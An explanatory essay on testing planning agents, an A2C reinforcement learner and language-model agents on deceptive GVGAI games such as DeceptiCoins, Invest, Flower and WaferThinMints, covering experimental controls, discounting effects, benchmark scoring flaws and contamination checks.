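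An agent can save many calls by recognising squares it has already reached. If it tries all six actions from each square, 900 calls are enough for 150 squares. On open floor where nothing else moves, 145 squares lie within eight moves of the avatar, so the agent can find everything up to nine moves away. In a narrow corridor it can search much further. This saving largely disappears when enemies are moving, because reaching the same square at a different time produces a different situation. This may partly explain why IceLab, Return42 and YoloBot passed the first level of DeceptiCoins every time but passed the second, where piranhas chase the avatar, only 2, 1 and 3 times out of ten.

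A failure within 40 milliseconds could therefore come from the time limit or from the way the agent searches. More time doesn't always help. Anderson tested OLETS, a tree-search agent that won a lot of games, with 40 and with 80 milliseconds per move. With the longer limit, its win rate over all 32 games rose from 59.8% to 60.5%, but it won no new games. Its win rate on the deceptive games fell from 69.8% to 68.5%, and its average score on Invest stayed at or below 5.

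But doubling the time is a weak test. For a search that checks every sequence, each extra move of depth takes six times as many calls, so twice the time adds less than half a move. OLETS's simulations are also only five moves long by default, and extra time doesn't lengthen them. The results show that OLETS needs more than a small increase in time, but not how it would do with a much longer horizon.

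*Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing* (2018) cites a broader experiment by Mark Nelson, who ran the sample Monte Carlo tree search agent on more than sixty GVGAI games and found that it lost less often when it had longer to plan. But fewer losses would not necessarily mean fewer failures on deceptive games. An agent that goes left in DeceptiCoins already wins, and no agent can lose Flower, so the tester has to check whether extra time changes the score or the route.

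### Controls

Four controls would resolve much of the uncertainty in these results. None of them requires a new kind of game.

- Run a random agent on every level, as many times as the other agents. Its results show how often an agent can pass without planning. Suppose it passes 30% of its runs. An agent with the same chance of passing would get at least five passes in ten runs about 15% of the time, so five out of ten would be weak evidence of anything better. Ten out of twenty would be more convincing, since it would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. If random play passes most of its runs, the mark is too low.
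- Repeat the test with much larger time budgets, such as 6, 36 and 216 times the original. Counting calls to the forward model, as the 2017 experiments on evolutionary planners did, prevents a faster computer from changing the results. The tester should also lengthen the rollouts separately.
- Mirror the layout. If the richer path in DeceptiCoins is on the right, build a second map with it on the left. An agent that compares the paths should pass both. One that always goes right will pass the original every time and the mirrored map never, giving it an average of 50%. Greedy Search is the obvious agent to try first.
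- Build a matched level without the trap, such as DeceptiZelda without its spiders or WaferThinMints without its exit, and keep everything else the same. If an agent passes 4 of 20 runs with the trap and 5 of 20 without it, the trap is probably not its main problem. If it passes 18 of 20 without the trap, the trap explains most of its failures. The tester should use the same pass mark on both levels and check that the agent can reach it on each.

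## Testing agents trained by reinforcement learning

A planning agent can use the forward model to check that a wall will close behind it or that the tenth mint is fatal, but a learning agent has to discover these things by playing the game many times. In 2019, Bontrager and colleagues tested a learning agent on four of the deceptive games. They used advantage actor-critic, or A2C, a popular algorithm that learns only from the game's rewards, without a model of the rules or a bonus for curiosity.

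### How A2C learns from delayed rewards

A2C trains an actor, which assigns a probability to each action, and a critic, which estimates the discounted reward the agent will earn from its current state. The two usually share most of their neural network.

Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the algorithm that A2C is based on. The agent plays up to five moves and then works backward through them. For the action it took at time t, it calculates the advantage,

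A = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ),

where r is the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor, V is the critic's estimate for a state s, and k is the number of moves from t to the end of the batch. The advantage measures how much better things went than the critic expected. The actor makes an action more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative, and the critic moves V(sₜ) toward the new estimate. A small bonus for unpredictable play discourages the actor from settling on one action too early.

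Several copies of the agent play at once. In the original version, A3C, each copy updates the shared network as soon as it finishes a batch. In A2C, the copies make one joint update. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020) says this makes better use of the same amount of play. A2C is the synchronous version, although the abstract of Bontrager and colleagues' paper expands the name as "Asynchronous Actor-Critic".

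In Invest, the value of a reward has to propagate back over many batches. Suppose the agent invests 3 points with Green early in training, when all the critic's estimates are near zero. Green returns 5 points 30 ticks later, long after the batch has ended, so the advantage of investing is about −3 and the actor becomes less likely to invest again. When the 5 points arrive, the critic raises its estimates for at most the five states just before them. The next time the agent invests, an earlier batch can end in one of those states, and the critic then raises its estimates for up to five more.

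The estimate has to pass back through about six batches to reach the payment to Green, 12 for Red and 18 for Blue. Each step usually takes many repetitions, because one update changes the network only slightly. A2C also doesn't store past games for reuse, so the critic can make progress only while the agent keeps investing, and the actor is meanwhile learning not to invest.

Even a nearly correct critic may estimate the repayment too low for the agent to make the payment. With γ = 0.99, Green's repayment is worth 3.70 points at the moment of payment, so the critic's estimate must be at least 81% of that for paying 3 points to look worthwhile. For Red, the estimate must be at least 85% of the repayment's discounted value.

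### The 2019 experiment

Bontrager and colleagues trained A2C on screen pixels, with 12 copies playing in parallel. For each environment, they trained five agents from different random starting points for five million frames each, enough for about 3,300 full games of Invest and 83,000 network updates. In earlier trials of 20 million frames, the agents had usually converged within two million. The researchers then ran A2C and six planning agents about 150 times on each game and watched videos of the play.

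The paper does not state the discount factor, but it was almost certainly 0.99. The paper says that the settings are the original paper's defaults as implemented by OpenAI. Mnih and colleagues used 0.99 in all their experiments, and OpenAI's code has the same default. *openai baselines refactored* (2018), a blog post about that code, found no separate file of A2C defaults that could change the value for particular games.

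The learning rate is less certain. Bontrager and colleagues report a constant rate of 0.007, ten times OpenAI's default of 0.0007, which falls during training. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) also reports 0.007 for similar experiments, so the value may be a deliberate choice or a repeated mistake. A replication should try both settings, since the higher rate could make the agent commit sooner to the first reward it finds.

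A2C can play many ordinary GVGAI games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) trained it for a million frames on each of eight games. It scored 1,200 on Seaquest, where the best planner they tested scored 638. But it never won Frogs, which gives no points until the player reaches the goal. Two of the three planners won Frogs every time. A2C can therefore fail because rewards are rare, even in a game without bait. The 2019 experiment had no matched levels without traps, so some of A2C's failures there could have the same cause.

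These are the average scores, with the three sizes of DeceptiCoins shown separately:

| Game | A2C | aStar | greedySearch | sampleMCTS | NovelTS | Return42 | YBCriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, small | 5.0 | 3.36 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, medium | 3.79 | 3.54 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, large | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
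| Invest | 69.6 | 17.53 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 190.12 | 10.91 |
| Flower | 228.86 | 604.99 | 6.83 | 392.73 | 298.51 | 329.73 | 300.73 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.21 | 1.92 | −5.15 | 5.73 | 8.75 | −2.66 | 5.2 |

The comparison is uneven because the planners had a forward model but no training and only 40 milliseconds per move, while A2C had trained on the game for hours. Bontrager and colleagues used the results to describe four types of deception, illustrating each mainly with one game.

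### DeceptiCoins: lack of hierarchical understanding

A2C learned the better path on the small and medium levels, although learning took several times longer on the medium level. YBCriber averaged 4 points on the medium level. If the better path gives 4 points and the other gives 2, A2C's average of 3.79 means it took the better path in about 90% of its games there.

This may explain an inconsistency in the paper. According to the results section, A2C learned the optimal strategy on the first two levels, but according to the conclusion, it learned the optimal policy on only one. The small level is the only one where no planner had a higher average than A2C. A2C solved one level if the tester requires the best result every time, and two if most of the time is enough.

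On the large level, A2C's score fell sharply early in training. Judging from the videos, it had learned to go for the coins but not that taking the near coin would cut it off from the rest. It went back and forth between the paths at first and later settled on the near one. Five of the six planners did no better.

Bontrager and colleagues attribute this to a lack of hierarchical understanding, since the agent has to learn many separate moves instead of making one choice. A simple model of exploration gives the same result. Suppose the avatar is in a corridor, with the near coin one square to the left and the first coin on the better path b squares to the right. An avatar that moves left and right equally often reaches the right-hand coin first with probability 1/(b + 1), which is 1/4 when b is 3 and 1/13 when b is 12.

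Once the actor has learned to prefer the near coin, the chance falls much faster. If the avatar moves left twice as often as right, the probability is

1 / (2ᵇ⁺¹ − 1),

or one in 15 when b is 3 and one in 8,191 when b is 12. On a small level, the agent still finds the better path often enough to correct an early preference for the near coin. On a large one it hardly ever does, so more training of the same kind would probably help little.

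Bontrager and colleagues point out that an agent treating each path as a single action would avoid this problem. An agent that chose one move at a time but explored more persistently might avoid it too. A2C's failure on the large level is therefore good evidence that it explored too little, and weaker evidence that it needed a hierarchy of actions.

### Flower: delayed gratification

On Flower, A2C's score rose at first, then fell. The videos show the agent finding a circuit through all the flowers and then completing it faster and faster, which left the flowers less time to grow. Anderson reports that the score ended far below where it started.

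A2C's final average was 228.86, compared with 604.99 for aStar. It was about 100 points below the 332 that a random agent scored in Anderson's later experiments. Return42 and YBCriber had almost the same averages in both sets of results, so both probably used the same level. If so, training made A2C worse than random play.

Bontrager and colleagues call this type delayed gratification and compare it with Walter Mischel's experiments, in which young children could have a second marshmallow if they waited before eating the first. The comparison fits the task better than the learner, because the children were told about the second marshmallow. A2C had to wait and receive the larger reward before it could learn that waiting was better.

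Once the agent collects flowers efficiently, it is unlikely to pause long enough to let them grow. Suppose the trained actor has a 5% chance of pausing at each step when it could pick a flower. A ten-step pause would happen about once in ten trillion attempts. The critic doesn't help much either, because it estimates future rewards assuming the agent will keep playing as it does now. It can learn that young flowers are worth little without any data on what a slower circuit would earn.

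Discounting could account for part of the early picking. With γ = 0.99, if the agent is going to pick a flower only once, waiting for it to grow from 9 points to 10 is worthwhile only if

10 × 0.99ᵐ > 9,

where m is the number of ticks the last point takes. The limit is about 10 ticks. Waiting for a flower to grow from 1 point to 2 would be worthwhile for up to 69 ticks. The paper does not give the growth rate, so A2C may have been right by its own standard to pick flowers a little early, but discounting probably doesn't explain why it picked them so young.

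A tester would learn more from a log of each flower's value when the agent picked it than from the total score. A patient agent would pick mostly fully grown flowers, while a fast but impatient one would pick many small ones.

### Invest: delayed reward

A2C averaged 69.6 points on Invest, more than every planner except Return42. All five agents learned to collect the coins, pay Green, and go to a corner on the far right. When Green reappeared, they returned, paid again and went back to the corner.

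The score was fairly high at the start of training because the untrained agent kept stepping onto all three bankers by accident. The agent then stopped using Blue, Red, and finally Green, in order from the longest delay to the shortest, before it learned to use Green again. If it had been reacting only to the size of the payment, it should have dropped Red first, since Red charges 7 points and Blue only 5. The order supports Bontrager and colleagues' explanation that A2C had trouble connecting a payment with a repayment that came much later.

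Discounting explains one of the refusals. At γ = 0.99, Blue's repayment is worth less than what the agent gives up for it, so A2C was right to refuse Blue given what it was trained to maximise. Red and Green still return more than they take after discounting, and a perfect learner with the same discount factor would have used both.

Red's advantage over Green does almost disappear, though. If the agent could use only one banker and walking took no time, investing forever would be worth

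(discounted repayment − cost) / (1 − γᵈ),

where d is the banker's delay. This is 2.68 points for Green and 2.67 for Red, even though Red earns twice as much per tick without discounting. But the agent can use both at once, for a total of about 5.35, so discounting still doesn't justify ignoring Red. There may be another reason to avoid it. The agent loses if it pays Red with fewer than 7 points, and unless the screen shows its total, it can't see whether it has enough.

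Training another agent with γ = 0.999 would help separate these explanations. Blue's later reward would then be worth 9.1 points, much more than the agent loses by using Blue. If the new agent used Blue, the earlier agent probably avoided it because of the discount. If the new agent still avoided Blue, it would have failed to learn the connection between using Blue and the later reward.

### The walk to the corner

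Nothing in the game rewards the agent for going to the corner. Bontrager and colleagues call this behaviour a superstition and compare it with an experiment that the psychologist B. F. Skinner published in 1948. A machine fed pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and the birds developed odd routines, such as elaborate dances. Skinner suggested that each bird had come to treat what it was doing when food arrived as the cause of the food.

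A2C's update rule could produce a similar habit. When a repayment arrives that the critic did not predict, the last few actions before it all get a large positive advantage, whatever they were. If the avatar was moving right, moving right becomes more likely, and an avatar that keeps moving right ends up against the right-hand wall. Once the critic learns to predict the repayment, the advantage shrinks and the updates stop reinforcing the habit, but there is little to remove it.

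The comparison with pigeons is only partly accurate, because the birds' food did not depend on their behaviour at all. A2C correctly learned that it had to pay Green, and only the walk was unnecessary.

Bontrager and colleagues also suggest that the walk may have served as a clock. The time it took to reach the corner correlated with the arrival of the repayment, so the critic could have used the avatar's position to estimate how soon the points were due. The network probably had no other way to track time, since the usual design for this setup has no memory beyond the frames it receives. They think that on a larger board the agent might also have learned to use the slower bankers.

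The score allows a rough check on this idea. Each investment with Green earns 2 points. If the agent started with between three and ten coins, it made 30 to 33 investments in 1,500 ticks, or one every 45 to 50 ticks. Green is away for 30 of those ticks, which leaves 15 to 20 for the walk back. If the walk out to the corner took as long, the agent arrived 10 to 15 ticks before Green returned and could not have used its position to time the rest of the delay. It also didn't need to know the exact time, because Green's absence from the screen meant that a repayment was coming.

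These figures are too rough to rule out that the agents use position as a clock, but changing the delay would test this. A designer could cut Green's delay to 15 ticks and train new agents. If position serves as a clock, the new agents should learn to turn back closer to Green. If the habit is an accident, the distance need not change.

Whatever its cause, the walk lost A2C about a third of the points it could have earned without learning to use another banker. An agent that stayed beside Green could have completed up to 50 investments and earned 100 points plus its coins.

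### WaferThinMints: subverted generalisation

A2C did worse on the mints than any of the planners, averaging −6.21. An agent that never ate a mint would finish with zero. Since a fatal tenth mint leaves the agent with about −11, A2C must have died in more than half of its games. If it scored nine points whenever it survived, it died in about three quarters of its games.

Bontrager and colleagues call this type subverted generalisation, and it matches the generality trap. In their videos, A2C went straight to the room with the first mints and ate them, then tried to avoid the rest, often until the waiter's mints trapped it. This suggests it learned that mints become dangerous, not simply that they are good. However, it may have judged the danger from its location or the number of mints on the board instead of from the green bar that shows how full the avatar is. A tester could find out by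 hiding the bar after training. If the score stayed the same, the agent wasn't using the bar.

Its other mistake was to fill up early, which left it vulnerable for the rest of the game. Bontrager and colleagues describe this as a failure to reason about waiting, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has almost no reason to wait. Nine points 1,000 ticks away are worth 0.0004 points now. The penalty for dying also shrinks the further away it is. If the agent ate nine mints immediately and died 80 ticks later, the discounted 20-point penalty would be slightly smaller than the 9 points gained. If it died 300 ticks later, the penalty would be less than one point.

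When future rewards are discounted, eating early and risking death later can be the right choice. The test used the undiscounted score, so this part of the failure comes from a mismatch between the test and the training objective, and better learning under the same objective might not remove it. Discounting does not justify dying soon after the first nine mints, and the average score doesn't show how often that happened.

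This was also the only environment where training had not converged after five million frames. The waiter's random mints mean that good play sometimes ends badly, which makes it harder to learn from a single game. Longer training might therefore raise the score here, unlike on the large level of DeceptiCoins.

### Were the rewards clipped?

Researchers who train agents on Atari games often clip rewards, replacing every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1, so that the same settings work for games with very different scores. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, the documentation for a common set of training tools, lists clipping as on by default. So does *atari wrappers*, a copy of OpenAI's code for preparing Atari games. Bontrager and colleagues say they used the Atari setup but do not say whether it included clipping.

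Clipping rewards at 1 would change what the results mean. In Flower, a flower worth 1 point and one worth 10 would both give the learner a reward of 1. The agent would then maximize its reward by collecting flowers as soon as they were worth anything. The fall in its score would be due to reward misspecification caused by the software, rather than a fault in the agent.

The results on Invest are strong evidence that the rewards were not clipped. With clipped rewards, paying Green would give a reward of −1, and the repayment would be worth only 0.74 after discounting. Red and Blue would be worse still. An agent trained on those rewards should have learned to keep its coins, yet all five agents learned to pay Green repeatedly. The only obvious way clipping could fit this result is if the game paid the 5 points in several instalments, each with its own reward.

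The behaviour on WaferThinMints is weaker evidence that rewards were unclipped. Clipping would reduce the 20-point penalty to 1, giving an agent little reason to avoid a tenth mint, but A2C apparently did try to avoid it. Since the paper describes one setup for all the games, the rewards in Flower were probably unclipped too. A tester should still report this setting, which can be changed with a single line of code.

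### Are these four separate failures?

The four types describe real differences in how training went. Anderson contrasts Flower, where the score rose during training and then collapsed, with Invest, where it fell at first and then partly recovered. Anderson adds that further experiments are needed to confirm that delayed gratification and delayed reward always differ in this way.

But the types of deception overlap. WaferThinMints is Bontrager and colleagues' example of subverted generalisation, yet they describe the failure to save the mints for later as delayed gratification. DeceptiCoins also requires the agent to pass up an early reward for a later one. With one main game for each type and only one learning algorithm, the experiment can't separate the effect of a type of deception from the effects of the game's other features.

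The results suggest that agents can fail on games of different types for the same reason. Too little exploration can explain both the results on the large level of DeceptiCoins and the failure to recover on Flower. Discounting explains the refusal of Blue and much of the early eating on WaferThinMints. Trouble passing value back over long delays probably explains why A2C never learned to use Red. These causes are more useful than the four types for choosing the next experiment, because each suggests a different change to the training.

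### What a solved level shows

A learning agent can also pass a test for the wrong reason, by memorising a route. Justesen and colleagues trained A2C for 60 million steps on one level of a GVGAI game called Zelda, where it averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 points. On the other four levels designed by people, it averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, mostly below a random agent's averages. When they trained it on four levels, it did well on all four but averaged only 1.91 on the fifth.

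An A2C agent that passed the small level of DeceptiCoins may have learned only to go right from the starting square. The waiter's random mints guard against this kind of memorisation in WaferThinMints, but DeceptiCoins has no similar protection. Testing the agent on a mirrored map, without further training, would show whether it could recognise the richer path in a new position.

An agent might fail the mirrored map without having been trapped by the coin, because a change of layout is difficult for A2C even in ordinary games. The tester would therefore need to train agents on many layouts, with the better path sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and then test them on new ones. Passing those tests would be much better evidence that an agent had learned to compare the paths.

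### Newer learners

The 2019 results come from one algorithm with nearly default settings, so they are limited evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Bontrager and colleagues noted that researchers had already modified deep reinforcement learning in many ways that might solve these games, and they planned to test other kinds of learner, including neural networks trained by evolution. Anderson's 2020 discussion of learning agents covers the same A2C runs and adds no newer algorithm. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, from the same year, also used A2C for its experiments on GVGAI games, because the algorithm was simple and had performed well before.

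Old software may make new tests harder to run. The code that connects learning agents to GVGAI was last updated in January 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms' record, *GVGAI GYM*. A test of a newer learner should start by rerunning A2C on the same installation. If A2C doesn't reproduce its old scores, a difference between the two learners could come from the software or the game files.

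## Testing language-model agents

A2C learned about the mints only by playing thousands of games. If the tester puts the rules in the prompt, a language model can read that the tenth mint is fatal before it makes its first move. This meets the 2018 condition that the player knows the rules, which A2C's pixel input did not meet. If the model still fails, the tester can't attribute the failure to ignorance of the rules.

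### Reading the trap in the rules

In Invest, a planner that adds up points within its horizon misses Red's repayment unless it looks at least 60 ticks ahead. A language model can subtract 7 from 15, which would be just as easy if the delay were 600 ticks. The delays that make a greed trap work on a planner may therefore have little effect on a model that compares totals.

Some traps are easier to recognize than others. In WaferThinMints, one rule is enough to reveal the trap. In DeceptiCoins, the model has to combine the rule about the wall with the positions of the coins on the map. The trap in Butterflies is even harder to recognize, because the model has to combine several rules to see the benefit of waiting.

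Unlike an agent with a forward model, a language model given written rules has to work out for itself where a series of moves leads, and it can make mistakes. If it can run code, it may write its own simulator and search that. It then becomes a planning agent, and the test partly measures the search program it wrote. Testers should report whether the model could run code.

### What GVGAI-LLM measured

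GVGAI-LLM, the benchmark used for the Sokoban results described earlier, converts 118 GVGAI games into text. Li and colleagues translate the VGDL rules into English, draw the level as a grid of characters, and list the objects' coordinates. The model replies with the number of one action and a one-line reason. By default it has no memory between moves, so each prompt contains the rules and the current map but no earlier states or actions.

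They ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, twice on each of 540 levels. It won 10.27% of its runs and never won on 477 of the levels. Its results on the deceptive games look much better:

| Game | Win rate | What a win requires under the published rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins | 60% | Reaching an exit by either path |
| DeceptiZelda | 100% | Leaving by any exit |
| Butterflies | 80% | Catching every butterfly, early or late |
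| Flower | 100% | Playing until time runs out |
| Invest | 0% | Lasting until time runs out without a negative score |
| WaferThinMints | 0% | Surviving until time runs out |
| WaferThinMints, apparently with the exit | 100% | Reaching the exit, with any number of mints |
| SisterSaviour | 50% | Rescuing all three hostages and killing the scorpion |

Most of these win rates can't show whether an agent fell for the trap, because an agent that does so in DeceptiCoins or DeceptiZelda still wins, and no agent can lose Flower. In the mints game, leaving early by the exit also counts as a win, and many planners seem to have done this in 2018.

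An agent that keeps its coins and never approaches a banker wins Invest every time, so the win rate favours the wrong behaviour. Unless the benchmark cut the games short, GPT-4o-mini lost because it paid bankers it couldn't afford. It may not have known what it could afford, since the published list of prompt components doesn't include the score. The list doesn't include the number of mints eaten either. A model with neither these numbers nor memory lacks information it needs, so its failure would not count as deception under the 2018 definition.

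SisterSaviour is the exception, because an agent can win only if it avoids the trap. If GPT-4o-mini really won half its games, it did far better than most of the planners in 2018. But each game in this benchmark has at most five levels, so the figure comes from at most ten runs. Five wins in ten runs would be compatible with a true win rate of about 24% to 76%.

The model may also have rescued the hostages without planning ahead. Its training text contains many stories in which rescuing hostages is good and killing them is bad, so the words alone could have led it to the right choice. A tester could replace the hostages with crates and offer 1 point for touching a crate and 2 for shooting it. If the model then starts shooting, it probably relied more on the story than on the rules when it rescued the hostages.

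Li and colleagues report results on the deceptive games only for GPT-4o-mini. They also compared nine language models, including Gemini-3-flash and DeepSeek-r3.2, but on six other games. Current leading models are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini, so its results are weak evidence of how those models would play the deceptive games.

### A score that penalises waiting

Besides win rates, the benchmark gives each game an overall score,

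S = (M + E + R + W) / 4,

where M is the share of steps that were "meaningful", E is higher when the run took fewer steps, R is the reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and W is the win rate. A step counts as meaningful if it changes the reward or the visible state of the game. Li and colleagues exclude doing nothing, walking into a wall, and moves that cancel each other out within four steps. This is a sensible way to detect an agent that is stuck. But an agent waiting beside a flower has to do one of these things.

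Suppose two agents play Butterflies, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The first catches everything by step 100 and scores 24 points, with 80% of its steps meaningful. The second lets the butterflies multiply, finishes at step 600 with 56 points, and has 30% meaningful steps. If R is the score divided by 56 and E is the share of the time limit left over, their overall scores are

(0.80 + 0.90 + 0.43 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.78 for the quick agent, and

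(0.30 + 0.40 + 1 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.68 for the patient one.

The patient agent more than doubled its points by waiting, but its overall score was lower than the other agent's. When both agents win, waiting raises the overall score only if R rises by more than M and E fall combined. Here R rises by 0.57, while M and E together fall by 1.0.

In Flower, every run lasts until time runs out, so two agents' scores can differ only in meaningful steps (M) and reward (R). An impatient agent with 70% meaningful steps and 40% of the best reward would tie with a patient agent with 10% meaningful steps and the full reward.

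GPT-4o-mini scored 0.868 on Flower, the highest of all the games. It won 100% of the time, and 71.6% of its steps were meaningful. By the formula, R and E must then add up to about 1.76, and since neither can exceed 1, E is at least 0.76. At least half of the score therefore comes from the guaranteed win and the length of the game, neither of which depends on whether the model waited.

Li and colleagues scale rewards between the lowest and highest seen in their own runs, so even R doesn't measure how close the model came to the best possible play. If GPT-4o-mini was the only agent in the 118-game sweep, its best run would get the maximum scaled reward even if the model played poorly.

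Some of the published figures also don't fit their definitions. DeceptiZelda's score is 0.320, although its win rate and meaningful steps alone should bring it to 0.33. Step efficiency, a separate measure, uses the average length of winning runs, yet Invest has a step efficiency of 0.975 despite having no wins. Anyone reusing these results should recalculate them from the logs.

The prompt adds to the problem because it includes the instruction "Avoid null actions." A model that constantly picks flowers may just be following that instruction. The published example, from another game, also contains strategy suggestions, such as collecting keys to unlock doors. In a deceptive game, similar suggestions could reveal the right strategy or steer the model toward the bait, depending on the wording.

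### Greedy choice in language models

Other experiments give more direct evidence of greedy behaviour, though in simpler tasks. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma2 on multi-armed bandits. In one version, the model faces a row of buttons, each with its own unknown average payout, and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. It must balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that might be better.

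With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after ten presses. Choosing at random would try about 99.5% of the buttons in 50 presses, but it would earn less because it would keep pressing bad ones. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about a quarter of the buttons. With twenty buttons, even the largest models tried 45%.

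The smallest model also tended to repeat the most frequent button in its history, regardless of its reward. When the researchers filled that history with repeats of one button, the model chose it 96% of the time. The largest model did this only 14% of the time but still favoured the best button it had already tried. Further training by reinforcement learning made the models explore more, though not optimally.

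This greed differs from the kind DeceptiCoins exposes because pressing a button never rules out a later reward, and the rewards from untried buttons are unknown. In a deceptive game with written rules, the model is given the rewards or can work them out, so it has less need to explore.

Schmied and colleagues also found what they call the knowing-doing gap. The models gave correct reasoning in 87% of cases, but in those cases they still chose the greedy action 64% of the time. In a deceptive game, a model with the same weakness could explain that the wall will close behind it and then take the near coin anyway. The models tested were small, however, with at most 27 billion parameters, and by default they could write only 256 tokens (short pieces of text) per move, including the action. Current models can reason at much greater length before they act.

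A model can also lose for reasons unrelated to greed. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on three small navigation games built for the study in GVGAI. Average win rates fell from about 40% on the easiest levels to 12% on the hardest, and the models were poor at stating where their avatar was. Turning on thinking mode, in which the models reason before answering, raised win rates by about 51, 28 and 27 percentage points in the three games. Giving the models a structured description of the rules' causes and effects helped only slightly overall, but it helped the largest model more.

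Li and colleagues found similar navigation failures. The agent's longest run of moves without progress averaged 137 steps in games it lost and 14 in games it won. In Flower, getting stuck could raise a model's score, just as slow play may have raised some planners' scores.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the newest models

Evidence about stronger models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games played on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026.

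By September, this gap had closed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% when the harness, the software that connects it to the game, let it carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It described the unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

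Smaller systems can also play these games well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open model, that scored 75.56 on limited hardware. The agent tests its guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files.

Given these results, GPT-4o-mini is a poor guide to what language models can do. A model that can discover the rules of a new game and plan with them should find the first level of DeceptiCoins easy when given the rules. If such a model fails, poor navigation is a less likely explanation.

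But a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a model will resist bait. The benchmark scores how few actions the model needs to complete each level, so no separate points total could lead the model away from the goal. Some of its games have an undo button, which would remove the irreversible step from a greed trap. Nothing changes between the player's turns, and each extra action lowers the score, so the benchmark doesn't reward waiting the way Flower does.

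Memory matters for GVGAI-LLM. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

Li and colleagues gave six models up to 20,000 tokens of earlier states, actions and chat, and found no statistically significant effect. They concluded that spatial reasoning was the bottleneck, not memory. This may be true of the older models they tested, but their experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. With five runs per level, even the difference between a model that won every run and one that won none would not have been significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. If a current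 model is tested with the memoryless default, its score could reflect how well it copes with forgetting its plan rather than how well it plans.

### Games the model may already know

The deceptive games have been public for years, and a model may have learned about them in training. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues described the wider GVGAI collection as openly accessible. Their paper and later ones explain the best strategy for each game in plain English. A model could benefit from these explanations without having memorised a level, for example by recognising a game about growing flowers and recalling that the player should wait.

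ARC Prize found signs of this kind of contamination in its earlier benchmarks. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the test prompt doesn't include the benchmark's name or the colour each number stands for. Gemini 3 Deep Think still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. This strongly suggests that the model's training data included data from the benchmark, but not that the model had memorised the answers to the private puzzles.

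Keeping the test levels private may not be enough. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, so private tests should differ substantially from the public examples. ARC-AGI-3 identifies its games by four-character codes because a descriptive name could reveal the goal or the rules. Including the name DeceptiCoins in a prompt carries the same risk.

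Changing the names and mirroring the map removes the most obvious clues, but a model could still recognise the structure. A stronger check is to change the rules so that the published strategy is wrong. For example:

- In WaferThinMints, make the sixth mint fatal instead of the tenth. A model relying on the published limit will die.
- In Flower, make each flower wither to zero soon after it reaches 2 points. A model that waits for 10 will get nothing.
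- In Invest, let Green take 3 points and return 2. A model that has learned to invest whenever it can will lose points.

The prompt must state the new rule as clearly as it stated the old one. A model that passes the original games but follows the old strategy in these versions is not planning from the rules it was given. It may have memorised the strategy or learned a more general habit of patience, and in either case its pass on the original games is weak evidence of planning.

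### How to run the test

The prompt should give the model everything the definition requires, including the current score, the number of mints eaten, the time left and the value of each reward. If the goal is the highest total score, the prompt should state that, but it should not include strategy advice or a warning against doing nothing. The model should be able to keep its notes and reasoning between moves. A run without memory can be a useful comparison, but it should not be the main result.

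The tester should also test separately whether the model can identify the best plan and whether it follows that plan. In one set of runs, the tester could give the model the rules and the starting map and ask which plan earns the most points. In another set, the model would play in fresh conversations without being asked this question, since being asked to compare plans might itself prevent the mistake.

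| Usually names the better plan | Usually follows it in play | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It planned from the rules, or remembered the answer |
| Yes | No | A knowing-doing gap, or poor navigation |
| No | Yes | Luck, or a habit such as rescuing hostages |
| No | No | It did not work out the consequences of the rules |

Testing agents on matched levels without the trap, as with the planners, can show whether they fail because they navigate poorly or because they don't act on what they know. Five runs per version are too few. With twenty runs per version, a drop from 18 passes without the trap to 10 with it would occur only about 1% of the time if the trap had no effect.

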